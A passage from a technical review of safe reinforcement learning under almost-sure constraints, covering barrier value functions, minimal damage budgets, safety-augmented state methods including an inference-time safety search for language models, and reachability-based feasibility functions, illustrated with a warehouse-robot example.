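$$\bar V^\pi(s) = V_r^\pi(s) + H^\pi(s), \qquad \bar Q^\pi(s,a) = Q_r^\pi(s,a) + B^\pi(s,a)$$

It requires bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. The proof has two cases:

- If the policy is feasible from $s$, damage has probability zero at every step. All the damage terms are then zero with probability one, so $H^\pi(s) = 0$ and the constrained value equals the ordinary return.
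- If the policy is infeasible from $s$, damage has a positive probability at some step, so $H^\pi(s)$ is minus infinity. If no reward exceeds $R$ in size, the discounted return lies between $-R/(1-\gamma)$ and $R/(1-\gamma)$. Adding a finite number to minus infinity gives minus infinity, which is also the constrained value.

The bound on rewards matters in the second case, because adding minus infinity to an infinite return would be undefined. The robot's task has no discounting, but its returns are still bounded because each run ends after at most two steps.

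Both papers print the principle with the same symbol on each side, as $V^\pi = V^\pi + H^\pi$, where $V^\pi$ is the constrained value and $H^\pi$ is the barrier. One can subtract $V^\pi$ from both sides to get $H^\pi = 0$ only if $V^\pi$ is finite, and whenever $H^\pi$ is minus infinity, $V^\pi$ is too. The printed identity is correct but hides the more useful fact that the agent can learn the finite part from reward alone.

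### A dependence in one direction

The principle holds for a fixed policy, and in that case the ordinary parts of a value function add up too. What sets the barrier apart is what happens when the agent looks for the best policy. The optimal barrier is

$$B^*(s,a) = \max_\pi B^\pi(s,a)$$

and it contains no reward. It is 0 if some policy can avoid damage with certainty after action $a$ in state $s$, and minus infinity if none can.

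The optimal barrier describes all safe policies at once. A policy is safe if it avoids every action whose optimal barrier is minus infinity, and it may choose freely among the rest. Each remaining action is harmless now and can lead only to states where at least one safe action is available. The barrier of a particular policy is less useful. Castellano and colleagues note in *Assured RL* that a poor policy can have a barrier of minus infinity at many state-action pairs where the optimal barrier is zero, because it takes unsafe actions later.

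The optimal reward part, on the other hand, does depend on the barrier:

$$\bar Q^*(s,a) = B^*(s,a) + \max_{\pi\ \text{safe}} Q_r^\pi(s,a)$$

The maximum covers only policies that choose a safe action whenever one exists. If it covered all policies, the agent could make the same mistake as an agent that adds separately optimised parts.

Suppose the robot has a third option at the start, "yard", which leads to a loading yard without risk. From there it can cross a traffic lane or go round it. Crossing ends the run with a reward of 12 and a damage probability of 0.05, while going round ends it with a reward of 5 and no damage. The best reward value of "yard" is 12 and its optimal barrier is 0. Their sum, 12, is higher than the 6 for "long", but a safe robot has to go round the lane and receives only 5. If the robot excludes the crossing from its reward calculation, it chooses "long".

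Evaluating both parts under one shared policy would also avoid this error, but only the barrier keeps the safety estimate independent of the reward.

### The barrier learner

The optimal barrier has its own Bellman equation. The sum of damage terms is the term for the first step plus the terms for all later steps, and the best value of the later terms is the barrier of the best action in the next state:

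$$B^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log(1-d) + \max_{a'} B^*(s',a')\right]$$

Because the barrier is always 0 or minus infinity, $B^*(s,a)$ is 0 only if every possible transition is harmless and leads to a state with at least one safe action. A single harmful transition makes the expectation minus infinity, whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.0001.

*Assured RL* relates the barrier to the probability $q^\pi(s,a)$ that a run ever does damage. If runs end at the first damage, $q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[d + q^\pi(s',a')]$, and Castellano and colleagues prove that the barrier is 0 exactly when this probability is 0. The barrier is minus infinity for both "slow" and "fast", so an agent that knows only the barrier cannot tell which is more dangerous.

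To learn the barrier from experience, the agent starts with a table of zeros and replaces the expectation with the transition it has just observed:

$$B(s,a) \leftarrow B(s,a) + \log(1-d) + \max_{a'} B(s',a')$$

Unlike the Q-learning update, this one needs no step size. The entry for a state-action pair stays at zero until the agent takes that action in that state and either observes damage or reaches a state whose actions all have entries of minus infinity. The entry then drops to minus infinity, which marks the pair as unsafe, and later observations cannot raise it.

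The learner never marks a safe state-action pair as unsafe. It marks a pair only if the pair causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked. A safe pair never causes damage, and it leads only to states with at least one safe action. Marking it would therefore require an earlier wrong mark on that safe action, so there can be no first wrong mark. The learner's only errors are unsafe pairs it has not marked yet.

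The robot's table changes in three steps. "Fast" usually gets its mark before "slow".

| Event | Fast | Slow | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First damage from "fast" | −∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First damage from "slow" | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Next try of "short" | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | 0 |

On average, the robot has to try "fast" 10 times and "slow" 50 times before each does damage. Once it has marked both, it needs only one more try of "short" to mark that too. "Short" never causes damage itself, but it leads to a passage where every action is marked. That leaves only "long", which has a return of 6.

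These steps don't depend on any reward, so the table would go through the same changes if "fast" earned 1,000 instead of 10. With that reward, a fixed penalty would have to rise above 994 / 0.1 = 9,940 to deter the robot from "fast". The robot can also reuse the barrier for another job in the same building if the transitions and the damage signal stay the same. If someone widened the passage so that both ways through it became safe, the robot would have to learn the barrier from scratch, because it cannot remove marks.

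The barrier must start at zero because its Bellman equation can have several solutions. Suppose the robot can only move back and forth between two harmless spots. A barrier of minus infinity at both satisfies the equation, because each value follows from the other, even though no damage can ever occur. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, analyse these solutions for deterministic transitions. In one solution, every state-action pair is marked unsafe. Each of the others corresponds to a region where the agent can stay safe forever but that it cannot enter from outside.

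An ordinary Bellman equation has a single solution because its discount factor makes the update a contraction, which brings any two estimates closer together. Many learned safety critics use a discount factor for this reason, but it makes them less accurate, so they need a cautious threshold. Castellano and colleagues keep the undiscounted equation and replace the table with a neural network. To keep the network from classifying everything as unsafe, they add state-action pairs that they already know are safe to its training data. On a simulated pendulum, this method led to fewer failures during training than a discounted critic did.

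### How long it takes to find every unsafe pair

The finite-time theorem is about a learner that can try any state-action pair on demand, as in a simulator. At each step, the learner picks an unmarked pair at random, observes one transition and updates the barrier. Let $T$ be the number of steps until its table equals the optimal barrier. Castellano and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le (L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\left(|S||A|+1\right)$$

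where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $\rho$ is a lower bound on every transition probability that is not zero. The theorem defines it only for moves between states, but the proof also needs it to hold for the probability of damage.

The lag $L$ measures how long the consequences of an unsafe action can be delayed. It is the number of layers of states from which no policy can guarantee safety. In the first layer, every action may do damage immediately. In each later layer, every action may do damage or lead to an earlier layer. For the robot, the passage is the only layer, so $L = 1$.

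The proof builds on a simpler problem, a multi-armed bandit with no states, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of $K$ machines. Machine $a$ does damage with probability $\mu_a$ per use, and the $M$ machines with $\mu_a > 0$ are unsafe. The agent discards a machine the first time it does damage. An unsafe machine therefore lasts $1/\mu_a$ uses on average, so the expected number of uses of unsafe machines is at most the sum of their $1/\mu_a$ values, however long the agent continues. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020), an earlier paper on this bandit problem, points out that this works because the agent only has to detect unsafe machines, not estimate their damage probabilities.

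If the agent picks at random among the remaining machines, it takes longer to find the last unsafe machines than the first, because most of its trials go to safe ones. Suppose every unsafe machine has a damage probability of at least $\mu_{\text{low}}$. While $j$ unsafe machines remain, the chance of finding one at the next trial is at least $\mu_{\text{low}}\, j/(K-M+j)$. Adding up the expected waiting times gives

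$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le \frac{1}{\mu_{\text{low}}}\left(M + (K-M)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{M}\right)\right)$$

The proof for MDPs treats each state-action pair as a machine that "fails" when it causes damage or leads to a state whose actions are all marked. A pair may have no chance of failing at first, because no actions in its next state are marked yet. Castellano and colleagues therefore compare the learner with a slower one that works through the layers in order and does not use evidence about later layers until it has finished the earlier ones. Every unsafe pair in the current layer then fails with probability at least $\rho$, so each layer is a bandit problem. A last stage finds the unsafe actions in states that also have safe ones, such as "short" at the robot's start, which makes $L+1$ stages in total. The original learner takes no longer on average than the slower one.

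One step in the published proof is wrong, but the theorem still holds. The step uses $\log(M+1)$ as an upper bound on the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/M$, but the logarithm is always smaller than the sum. With one unsafe machine among ten and a damage probability of 0.1, the expected time is 100 trials, but the paper's simplified bandit formula gives about 72. The bound for MDPs is loose enough to remain valid despite the error, because it counts all state-action pairs in each of at least two stages.

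For the robot, the bound is 2 × 4 / 0.02 × log 5, or about 644 trials. The exact average is about 165, of which 113 are exposure, meaning trials of pairs from which safety is no longer certain. The exposure includes 10 trials of "fast", 50 of "slow" and about 53 of "short". The learner keeps trying "short" until it has marked both actions in the passage. Two of the 165 trials do damage, because the learner stops using "fast" and "slow" after the first damage from each.

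Although the expected time is finite, the learner can't tell when it has finished, because an unmarked pair may be unsafe but not have done damage yet. If "slow" did damage once in 5,000 runs, the robot would need 5,000 tries on average to find out and would treat "slow" as safe until then. A learner that knows $\rho$ and $L$ can decide in advance how many trials to run. If it multiplies the bound by $1 + \log(1/\delta)$ and runs that many trials, the barrier will be correct with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the robot, 99% confidence takes about 3,600 trials. How such numbers compare with the number of trials needed to learn a good policy is disputed.

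The speed also depends on the limit being exactly zero. Suppose a machine may do damage in up to 10% of its uses. One instance of damage then doesn't show that the machine is over the limit, so Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test, which accumulates evidence until it clearly points to a rate above the limit. The test has to leave a gap between the rates it accepts and the rates it rejects, and it sometimes discards an acceptable machine. With a gap of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of wrongly discarding a machine whose rate is 5% or less, the test needs at least 145 uses on average to reject a machine just over the limit. With a limit of zero, the same machine would be discarded after about 10 uses.

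Under a limit of zero, a tiny risk counts as much as a large one. If "long" also did damage once in a million runs, the learner would eventually mark every action at the start as unsafe and have no way to choose the least dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) offers a partial remedy for tasks that can tolerate a fixed number of violations, which is to add the number of violations still allowed to the state.

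### Assured Q-learning

Assured Q-learning combines the barrier learner with ordinary Q-learning. The agent keeps two tables, $B$ and $Q$, which both start at zero. At each step it does the following:

1. It chooses an unmarked action, either at random or mostly the one with the highest $Q$, and observes the reward, the damage signal and the next state.
2. It updates $B(s,a)$ with the barrier rule.
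3. It moves $Q(s,a)$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, as in ordinary Q-learning.
4. It adds $B(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a)$, which changes nothing if the pair has no mark and otherwise makes the value minus infinity.

The fourth step also affects the third. Marked actions are worth minus infinity, so the maximum over next actions skips them, and the reward values gradually come to describe only safe behaviour. If the robot could also choose the yard, it would at first value "yard" at up to 12, then lower that value towards 5 after marking the crossing.

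Without the yard, the value of "short" approaches 10 while neither action in the passage is marked. It falls towards 8 once the robot marks "fast". After the robot has also marked "slow", the value of "short" drops to minus infinity the next time the robot tries it, leaving "long" as the best action.

Castellano and colleagues prove that these values converge with probability one for the version that can try any pair on demand, if rewards are bounded and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The equation printed for the limit leaves out the reward and the discount factor, which would make it the same as the barrier's own equation. With both restored, it is

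$$\bar Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \log(1-d) + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The argument relies on the barrier being complete after a finite time. From then on, the agent runs ordinary Q-learning on the safe pairs. This converges from any finite starting values, so earlier overestimates fade. The value of a safe pair never becomes minus infinity, because every state it can lead to has at least one safe action.

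Removing unsafe actions from the agent's choices makes the barrier work like a shield. *RECREG* (2026) gets a similar result by giving barred actions a value of zero, which works when rewards are never negative.

Excluding marked actions also keeps random exploration from repeating them, which an infinite penalty alone cannot do. In *Assured RL*, Castellano and colleagues compared their method with plain Q-learning in a small maze, using 1,000 agents of each kind. The plain agents received a reward of minus infinity for hitting a wall, and both kinds learned to reach the goal at a similar rate. The assured agents eventually stopped hitting walls, but the plain agents continued because they chose a random action in 10% of their steps, sometimes one they already valued at minus infinity.

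The episodic version in *Assured RL* also ends the episode if the agent reaches a state where every action is marked unsafe. It treats this as damage, so the agent can learn from the mistake without waiting for a collision. This works in a simulator or where someone can step in, but a car that is already too close to an obstacle to stop cannot end its episode early.

### The navigation experiment

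Castellano and colleagues tested whether learning the barrier first helps with a later task. A simulated robot moved at a constant 0.5 metres per second through a 5 by 5 area with an obstacle in the middle. It chose a new heading every half second, and hitting the obstacle or an outer wall counted as damage. Dividing the area into 21 by 21 positions and the heading into 8 directions gave 3,528 states, or 28,224 state-action pairs with 8 actions.

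The robot first learned the barrier without any task. In each of 2 million episodes, it started in a random state and chose at random among actions not yet marked unsafe, until it did damage or had taken 100 steps. It then had to reach a goal near one corner, starting from another. Its reward at each step was minus its distance from the goal, with an extra 100 for arriving and −100 for a collision. The assured agent used the finished barrier to exclude unsafe actions, while a plain Q-learning agent had to learn from the rewards alone.

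To measure progress, the experimenters ran each agent 100 times without random exploration. The assured agent reached the goal in all 100 runs at every stage they tested. Plain Q-learning reached it in 49 runs after 20,000 episodes and in 49 after 50,000. When both succeeded, the assured agent usually needed fewer steps, even though it stayed farther from the obstacle.

Before the task began, the assured agent had the results of 2 million episodes in the same area, 40 times as many as the plain agent's 50,000. The experiment therefore shows that a known barrier makes a later task easier, which is useful if the robot will do many tasks in the same place. It does not show that learning the barrier and then the task takes less total experience than learning the task directly.

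The reward may have put the plain agent at a further disadvantage. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, staying one unit away from the goal forever is worth −100, about the same as a collision. An agent that had not yet found the goal could therefore earn a higher return by crashing than by moving safely farther from the goal. A larger collision penalty might have narrowed the gap, but the experiment did not test one.

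The coarse grid probably explains part of the assured agent's caution. Each cell is about a quarter of a unit wide, so the same action can cause a collision from one point in the cell and not from another. A single collision marks the action as unsafe for the whole cell, even at points where it is safe. The agent also observes only the cell, not the robot's exact position, so the next cell can depend on more than the current cell and action. The finite-time theorem assumes it doesn't, so the theorem does not directly cover the experiment.

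## Allowing a fixed amount of damage

Many tasks can tolerate some damage. The operator of a robot with a padded bumper might accept three light collisions per shift, but never a fourth. The total damage in a run must then be at most a budget $\Delta$ with probability one. Castellano and colleagues study this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, for tasks that have finitely many states and actions and are sure to end.

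### Why the agent has to remember past damage

A policy that depends only on the current state cannot solve this problem in general. In the paper's example, there is one state with two actions. "Left" earns 1 unit of reward, does 1 unit of damage and leads back to the same state, while "right" ends the run and earns nothing. With a damage budget of 5, the best policy chooses "left" five times and then "right", for a return of 5. A policy that depends only on the state must choose "left" with the same probability $p$ every time. It does damage six times or more with probability $p^6$, which is zero only if $p$ is zero. The only such policy that meets the limit therefore always chooses "right" and has a return of 0.

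Adding the remaining budget $K_t$ to the state solves this problem. The budget starts at $\Delta$ and falls by one whenever the agent does damage. The agent breaks the limit only if it does damage when $K_t = 0$, so a new damage signal can mark only those transitions. This turns the problem into one with a damage limit of zero, and the separation principle holds again. Castellano and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent and that $K_t$ is all the agent needs to remember about the past.

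Suppose the warehouse robot makes two deliveries in one run, with the same choice of routes each time, and may do damage once. If it can't tell whether it has already done damage, it can take the fast route for only one delivery and must use "long" for the other, for a return of 16. If it knows its remaining budget, it can drive fast on the first delivery and again on the second unless it did damage on the first. Its expected return is then 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 19.6.

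### The minimal budget

Castellano and colleagues point out in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* that the agent could learn a separate barrier for each remaining budget. This would multiply the size of the table by $\Delta + 1$. Most of the larger table is redundant, because an action that is safe with some budget is also safe with a larger one. The agent only needs to store the smallest budget with which each action is safe.

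This number is the minimal budget $k_*(s,a)$, the smallest budget with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of staying within the limit. A policy meets the limit if it never chooses an action whose minimal budget exceeds the budget that remains. The minimal budget obeys the recursion

$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s' \in F(s,a)} \left( \min_{a'} k_*(s',a') + m(s,a,s') \right)$$

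where $F(s,a)$ is the set of states that can follow, and $m(s,a,s')$ is 1 if the move from $s$ to $s'$ can do damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum picks the worst next step that can happen, because the budget has to cover it. The minimum picks the best later action, because the agent controls that choice.

To solve the recursion, the agent sets every entry to zero and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to the whole table until no entry changes. The warehouse robot needs two sweeps for a single delivery.

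| | Fast | Slow | Short | Long | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one sweep | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After two sweeps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Another solution | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a budget of 0, only "long" is available and the return is 6. A budget of 1 has no effect on the robot's behaviour, because one delivery can do damage at most once. The robot can then take the short route at full speed, which raises the return to 10 but does damage in a tenth of its runs. A limit of 0.05 on expected damage allows a return of 8.75.

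The last row of the table shows why the starting values matter. Adding the same number to every entry of a solution raises both sides of the recursion equally, so the result is also a solution. The one in the last row requires a budget of 1 even at the end of the run, where no damage can occur. An agent that started with ones everywhere would end up with this solution and take the long route unnecessarily. Larger entries on the right-hand side never make the result smaller, so estimates that start at zero cannot overshoot the minimal budget, and Castellano and colleagues prove that they converge to it.

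The minimal budget can also be infinite. Suppose a robot is stuck under a shelf and can only force its way out. Each attempt does one unit of damage and leaves the robot stuck with probability one half. The expected damage is only 2, but the robot exceeds a budget of 10 with probability 1/1,024, and no finite budget is certain to be enough. The estimates of the minimal budget therefore grow without limit, as 1, 2, 3 and so on. An agent with a budget of $\Delta$ can cap its estimate at $\Delta + 1$, since it may not take an action that needs more than $\Delta$.

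One number per action replaces the separate barriers, but the reward values still depend on the remaining budget. In the example with two deliveries, the second delivery has a value of 10 when the robot has a budget of 1 and 6 when it has none. The agent therefore has to learn reward values in the larger state space, although it can skip every combination of state and budget in which all actions require more than the remaining budget.

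### Learning only what can happen

Like the barrier, the minimal budget depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Castellano and colleagues call an estimated model consistent if it gives positive probability to exactly the combinations of next state and damage that can really occur. Any consistent model yields the correct minimal budgets, even if its probabilities are far off.

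The agent can build such a model by trying every action in every state $N$ times and recording what happens. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\mu$, the agent misses a given outcome with probability at most $(1-\mu)^N$, which is no more than $e^{-\mu N}$. There are at most $2|S|^2|A|$ outcomes to observe, so the model is consistent with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

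For one delivery, the robot has three states (counting the end of the run) and two actions, and the rarest outcome has a probability of 0.02. For 99% confidence, the formula gives about 410 trials of each action.

Like the barrier learner, the agent can err only by being too permissive, because the maximum is taken over fewer cases when an outcome is missing.

### A cap compared with an average

Castellano and colleagues returned to the example with "left" and "right" to compare this kind of limit with a limit on expected damage. Under an expected limit of $c$, the best policy that depends only on the state chooses "left" with probability $c/(1+c)$, which is 5/6 for a limit of 5. This policy and the one with a budget of 5 both have an expected damage and an expected return of 5. The budget policy does exactly 5 units of damage in every run, while the other does none in a sixth of its runs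 and more than 5 in about a third, since $(5/6)^6 \approx 0.335$. Lowering the expected limit to 1 would reduce the share of runs with more than 5 units of damage to under 2%, but would also reduce the expected return to 1.

In a second version, "left" does damage with probability 0.6. Both policies now earn about 8.3 on average. The budget policy still never earns less than 5, while the policy that limits expected damage earns nothing in about one run in nine.

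The budget policy also satisfies the limit on expected damage and is just as good by that standard. The limit therefore allows reliable behaviour but gives the agent no reason to prefer it. An algorithm that considers only policies based on the current state will not find the budget policy.

### A continuous budget for deep reinforcement learning

Tables of minimal budgets require a finite number of states and damage that comes in whole units. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the same idea to neural networks, continuous states and costs of any non-negative size. The name is short for "safety augmented". The agent's state includes a safety budget $z$, which starts at the limit $\xi$ and changes at each step according to

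$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. Dividing by $\gamma_c$ accounts for the fact that later costs count for less, and it keeps the update the same at every step. In the experiments $\gamma_c$ was 1, so the update was a plain subtraction.

Costs are never negative, so an agent that has exceeded the limit cannot get back under it. The total cost therefore stays within the limit exactly when $z$ never falls below zero. The method keeps the ordinary reward while $z$ is at least zero and replaces it with $-n$ as soon as $z$ is negative, where $n$ is a large number. The agent learns a single value function of the state and the budget, so unlike the barrier method, this method does not produce a separate estimate of safety. Designers can implement the change in a wrapper around the environment without modifying the learning algorithm.

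Sootla and colleagues assume bounded rewards, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that change continuously with the state and action. Under these assumptions, they prove that the problem has a Bellman equation for every finite penalty $n$, and that its optimal values approach those for an infinite penalty as $n$ grows. If the infinite-penalty problem has an optimal policy with a finite value, that policy stays within the limit with probability one, because any chance of exceeding it would make the policy's value minus infinity. However, the agent trains with a finite penalty, and they acknowledge that in some settings its policy may not be close to the almost surely safe one.

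On a pendulum swing-up task, they added the budget to three standard algorithms, and all the resulting policies stayed within the limit in every test run. Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms sometimes exceeded it, as did constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts each policy update by its estimated effect on cost. On a double pendulum, the Lagrangian method and CPO met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. An average within the limit can therefore include unsafe runs even when transitions are not random.

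Removing the budget from the state while keeping the penalty made the double-pendulum agent too cautious. It left much of its budget unused and did the task worse, presumably because its state no longer showed how much was left. The same change did little harm on the single pendulum, where all test runs began near the same position and used up the budget at a similar rate.

Because the state includes the budget, a designer can also change the limit after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 worked about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although some runs went over the limit. Policies stayed within the limit more reliably when they were trained with random budgets between 5 and 100.

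The results were more mixed on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with dozens of sensor readings. A few runs still exceeded the limit, and a few others stayed safe by forgoing most of the task reward, which lowered the average return. The Lagrangian method and CPO had higher average returns but regularly exceeded the limit. On the double pendulum, the size of the penalty, $n$, had a small effect. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over the limit, but values of 10,000 and above increased that number, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

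The method does not prevent violations during training, a problem that *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) addresses. Sootla and colleagues also tested only one constraint at a time. Each additional constraint would add a variable to the state and could slow learning.

### A safety budget for language models

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use a safety budget while a language model writes an answer. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). A separate cost model scores the harm in the unfinished answer, and the budget falls accordingly. Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches among the continuations the language model proposes.

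InferenceGuard searches in blocks of 32 tokens, sampling 128 or 512 continuations, scoring them and keeping the best quarter. A small critic takes the language model's internal activations as input and has two outputs. One predicts whether any budget will be left at the end of the answer, and the other predicts how helpful the finished answer will be. If the first output is above 0.5, the second becomes the score. Otherwise the continuation receives a large penalty. Ji and colleagues train the two outputs separately, so they can change the penalty without retraining the critic.

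The critic learns from complete answers by the original language model, so its safety output predicts whether that model's usual continuation would stay within the budget. The minimal budget instead indicates whether any continuation could. The method may therefore penalize a partial answer that could still be completed within the budget.

The theorem behind the title extends the result from *Sauté RL* to the model's internal activations. If these activations preserve all the information about costs and transitions, and an optimal policy with finite cost exists under an infinite penalty, then that policy is safe with probability one. InferenceGuard only approximates that policy. When a round of sampling finds no safe continuation, InferenceGuard samples again, blocking the failed tokens at the positions where they appeared. If the last round also finds none, it continues with the unsafe candidates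 it has.

In tests on a public set of safety prompts with a budget of 10, 91.04% of answers stayed within budget for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% did for Beaver-7B-v3, a safety-trained model of the same size. About 9% of Alpaca's answers therefore went over budget, despite the "almost surely" in the paper's title. Several comparison methods subtracted the cost times a fixed multiplier of 5. Some of these had a reasonable average cost, but all of them produced answers over budget. Ji and colleagues used the same multiplier for all of them, so a better choice might have narrowed the gap.

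The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so these rates measure agreement with that model, not how often a person would find an answer harmful. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to future work.

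## Learning safety and reward together, region by region

The hard barrier and the minimal budget reflect only whether damage can happen. The barrier is 0 both for a car creeping towards a wall and for one that must brake at full force immediately to avoid hitting it. Once a car can no longer stop in time, its barrier is minus infinity, whether it will touch the wall gently or hit it at high speed. Many tasks provide more information. A car's sensors, for instance, can measure the distance to the wall at every step. Reachability-based methods turn such measurements into a graded estimate of safety, which the agent learns together with its reward value and its policy.

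### The worst moment still to come

For a car at distance $d$ from a wall, the constraint function is $h = -d$, and values above zero again mark a violation. If transitions are deterministic, the safety value of a policy is the highest value of $h$ along its trajectory. The safety value of a state is the lowest such maximum that any policy can achieve:

$$F^\pi(x_0) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(x_t), \qquad F^*(x_0) = \min_\pi F^\pi(x_0)$$

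A state is feasible exactly when $F^*$ is zero or less. The magnitude of $F^*$ is the agent's safety margin in a feasible state and the smallest violation the agent can achieve in an infeasible one.

The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory that computes the states from which a system can reach a given set, here the set of all violations. In their tutorial on feasibility, Yang and colleagues explain that the exact computation solves a differential equation on a grid of states. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so researchers have turned to learned approximations.

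Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop from speed $v$, so its safety value is $F^*(d,v) = v^2/4 - d$. At 6 metres per second it needs 9 metres, so the value is −1 and the car can stop with a metre to spare. At 7 metres per second it needs 12.25 metres, so the value is 2.25 and a collision is already unavoidable, even though $h$ is −10 at both speeds.

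The safety value has its own Bellman equation, with a maximum where the ordinary equation has a sum:

$$F^*(x) = \max\left\{h(x),\ \min_a F^*(x')\right\}$$

The worst moment is either now or later, and the agent's next action can affect only what happens later. If the car at 6 metres per second brakes for one second, it is then 5 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second, and its value is still −1. If it coasts for that second, it is 4 metres from the wall at 6 metres per second, and its value rises to 5. The higher value marks coasting as a mistake before the car hits the wall.

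### What discounting does to the region

Like the barrier's equation, this one can have several solutions. For a car standing still 1 metre from the wall, the equation is $F = \max\{-1, F\}$, which is true for −1 but also for 5 or 500. A learner that starts with too high an estimate for this state never corrects it. According to *λ-Reachability* (2026), the equation does not induce a contraction, so an agent cannot use it directly as a learning target.

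The usual remedy is a discounted version, which Yang and colleagues credit to Fisac and colleagues (2019):

$$F(x) = (1-\gamma)\,h(x) + \gamma \max\left\{h(x),\ \min_a F(x')\right\}$$

One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ it ends at the current step, and only the current value of $h$ counts. For any estimate above −1, the standing car's equation is now $F = -(1-\gamma) + \gamma F$, whose only solution is −1. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so learning converges from any starting values.

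However, discounting lowers the value of a state whose worst moment lies ahead, so an infeasible state can look feasible if the violation is far enough away. A feasible state never looks infeasible as a result. With steps of a tenth of a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, the car at 7 metres per second has a discounted value of about 0.9 instead of 2.25, which is still positive and so still infeasible. At 6.5 metres per second the car needs 10.56 metres to stop and is also infeasible, but its discounted value is about −0.5, so it looks feasible. With $\gamma = 0.95$, even the car at 7 metres per second looks feasible, with a value of −2.9.

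The error disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but convergence slows. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some earlier discounted versions for changing what the reachable set means. It proposes an operator meant to keep the boundary at zero in the right place, and reports close agreement with grid solutions in numerical tests.

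### Three ways to mark the same region

Yang and colleagues define a feasibility function as any function that is zero or less inside a feasible region and positive outside it. The safety value is one example, and they describe two others that need only a binary cost $c(x)$, which is 1 if $h(x) > 0$ and 0 otherwise.

- The cost value function is the discounted sum of future costs, which the cost critic in a Lagrangian method also estimates.
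- The constraint decay function is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. It obeys $F^\pi(x) = c(x) + (1-c(x))\,\gamma F^\pi(x')$ and is 1 during a violation and 0 if none ever occurs.

The table compares the three for a car that starts 10 metres from the wall and brakes as hard as it can. The time step is again a tenth of a second and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The cost value is for a simulation that lets the car pass through the wall and stay there, and the safety value is undiscounted.

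| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Cost value | Constraint decay | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 12.25 | 81 | 0.81 | 2.25 |
| 12 | 36 | 90 | 0.90 | 26 |

All three functions put the boundary between 6 and 7 metres per second, but only the safety value distinguishes the two safe cars. However, discounting can move the safety value's boundary, because the safety value mixes negative and positive numbers, which can cancel. The other two functions add up or scale quantities that are never negative, so they are zero only if no violation ever happens, and discounting does not move their boundary.

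The choice also matters once a violation is unavoidable. An agent that minimises the constraint decay function delays the first violation as long as it can, even if the delay makes the violation worse. An agent that uses the cost value tries to spend little time in violation, while one that uses the safety value tries to keep the worst violation small.

Control barrier functions are feasibility functions too. In the tutorial's braking task, Yang and colleagues chose one with the same formula as the safety value. The controller still slowed down earlier than one using the safety value, because the barrier constraint also limits how fast the value may rise. With their setting, a car whose value is −1 may reach at most −0.9 in the next step. The safety value's constraint lets it rise to 0, so the car can keep its speed until it reaches the boundary.

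### Feasible Policy Iteration

A safety value can replace expected cost in a Lagrangian method. According to the tutorial, Yu and colleagues did this in 2022 with reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises return subject to a limit on the safety value. RESPO (Ganai and colleagues, 2023) also uses a reachability function as a constraint. Such a constraint depends on a state's whole future rather than an average over runs. However, training with a multiplier can still oscillate.

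Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do without a multiplier. They divide the states into two regions and give the agent a different objective in each. The algorithm extends policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Each round has three steps:

1. Policy evaluation computes the reward value $V^\pi$ of the current policy from $V^\pi(x) = r(x,\pi(x)) + \gamma V^\pi(x')$.
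2. Region identification computes the feasibility function $F^\pi$ of the same policy. The states with $F^\pi(x) \le 0$ form its feasible region $X^\pi$, from which this policy stays safe forever.
3. Region-wise improvement changes the policy. Inside $X^\pi$, the agent picks the action with the highest $r + \gamma V^\pi(x')$ among those that keep the next state in $X^\pi$. Outside, it ignores reward and picks the action that makes the feasibility function as small as possible.

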